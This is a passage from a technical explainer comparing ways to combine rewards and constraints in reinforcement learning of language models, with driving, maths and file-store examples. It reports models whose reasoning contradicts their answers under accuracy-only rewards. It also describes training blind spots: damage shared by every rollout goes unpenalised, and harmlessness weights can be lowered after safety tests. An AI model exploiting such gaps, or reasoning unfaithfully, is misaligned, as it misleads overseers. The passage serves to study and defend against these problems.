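The order of adding and normalising matters here too. If the program multiplies the raw scores by their multipliers and adds them before normalising, the effective weight on each normalised score is

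multiplier × spread of that score / spread of the total

When nearly all rollouts in a group obey a rule, or nearly all break it, the score for that rule varies little, so even a large multiplier may have a weak effect. If the program instead normalises each score before adding them, the multiplier is the effective weight. Girgis and colleagues also argue that adding the scores before normalising lets one multiplier disturb the balance among the other scores. Their formula doesn't support this within a single group, because it divides every score by the same number, the spread of the total. The multiplier can still change how much one group counts relative to another.

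They tested both orders on a driving benchmark, where a model plans a car's path. Four rules cover collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights, and breaking any of them reduces that scene's score to zero. The constrained methods had a target of 99% compliance with the first three. The table shows results on real scenes, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Training | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
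|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO on the gated overall score | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Constrained GRPO, adding first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

Training directly on the gated score made the car collide more often, although any collision reduced the score to zero. Girgis and colleagues explain that the gate removes the learning signal as soon as the model breaks any rule. Normalising first gave the best overall score, but its score for staying on the drivable area, 0.928, was well short of the target. On synthetic scenes, PPO with multipliers did slightly better, scoring 0.536 against 0.516.

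A smaller experiment used a grid with lava and a battery that could run low, and allowed each kind of violation at a rate of 1%. Adding before normalising kept violations near zero, while normalising first let them rise towards the limit, which Girgis and colleagues count as good use of the allowance. A company might prefer to keep violations near zero unless the extra ones let the agent do noticeably more work.

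In tests on school mathematics problems, brevity was the main reward and correctness was a constraint. With a seven-billion-parameter model, constrained GRPO answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% for GDPO, whose answers were about half as long. PPO with multipliers reached 89.1%. GDPO might have closed some of the gap with a lower weight on brevity.

#### Rules about reasoning

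In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) used constraints to stop models from giving the right answer after reasoning that contradicts it. They trained a model on questions about the positions of objects in images. When they rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% during training, but contradictions, which a log of accuracy alone would have missed, rose from 7.4% to 26.1%.

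They then tried several ways of rewarding consistent reasoning and accurate descriptions of the image:

| Method | Accuracy | Contradictory reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards, then normalise | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Multiply the rewards, then normalise | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Normalise separately, fixed multipliers | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Normalise separately, adjustable multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement came without adjusting the multipliers, and contradictions were slightly rarer when the multipliers stayed fixed. The comparison is imperfect because the last two methods also used an extra reward for describing the image accurately.

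During training, the researchers scored consistency only for correct answers, so that the model couldn't meet the target with coherent but wrong ones. Scoring damage only when an agent succeeds would be a mistake, since it would hide all the damage the agent does when it fails.

#### When every rollout does damage

None of these methods penalizes damage when every rollout in a group does the same amount. Suppose four rollouts each destroy a whole store, and two of them also finish the job. Every damage score equals the group's average, so the damage advantage is zero for all four. The two successful rollouts each get an advantage of 0.87 for progress, so the model learns to repeat them.

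Normalising each reward separately still loses a signal that is constant within a group, although Kancheti and colleagues suggest otherwise. The constant cancels when the average is subtracted, whether the rewards are combined before or after normalising. The average damage in the batch will raise the multiplier, but the damage signal it multiplies will still be zero. Training on this prompt can discourage destruction only once some rollout does less damage than the others.

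A developer can detect the problem by logging how many groups contain damage but no variation in damage. One possible remedy is to compare the rollouts with something outside the group. PPO does this with its second network, which can predict less damage than all four rollouts caused. A developer could also add a recorded harmless failure to the group as a reference, but the training algorithm would have to account for a rollout that the current model didn't produce.

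### One policy per reward

Liang and colleagues propose keeping the rewards separate for most of training and combining policies instead. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns what to avoid. All the policies use the same language model, but each has its own learned prefix.

When the model writes, each policy gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. PRISM combines these scores as

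combined logit = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ − γz₋

Here zₖ comes from the positive policy for reward k, z₋ comes from the negative policy, and the sum of the α's minus γ must equal 1. The developer can change the α's and γ without retraining. The extra policies add computation for each token, although the program can run them in parallel.

For the file store, the progress policy would learn to prefer S to T, and the harmlessness policy would learn the reverse. These preferences don't cancel during training, but they can when the policies are combined to choose the next token. If one policy scores a bulk deletion command 2 higher than a careful check, and the other scores the check 2 higher, equal weights produce a tie.

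The negative policy's training score doesn't rank one kind of failure as worse than another either. The score is high for a rollout that does badly on any reward, and the formula treats all the rewards alike. In a group of S and T, each rollout has one advantage of 0.71 and one of −0.71, so both get the same score. A company that wants destruction to count as a worse failure would have to add that preference to the formula.

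On the science questions, PRISM scored 62.7 overall with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Most of this lead came from following the required format. With Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM scored 69.3, only 0.6 points above ordinary GRPO. The paper also reports a lead of 8.0 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this depends on an apparent error. One of the averages in PRISM's overall score is given as 58.45, but the three results it is meant to summarize average 47.62. Correcting this reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

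Adjustable weights are convenient when users want different balances of brevity and detail, but they also let someone reduce the influence of the harmlessness policy after the safety tests are over. The log should therefore record the mixing weights for every episode, and a company that changes them should repeat its damage tests before using the new mixture on clients' files.
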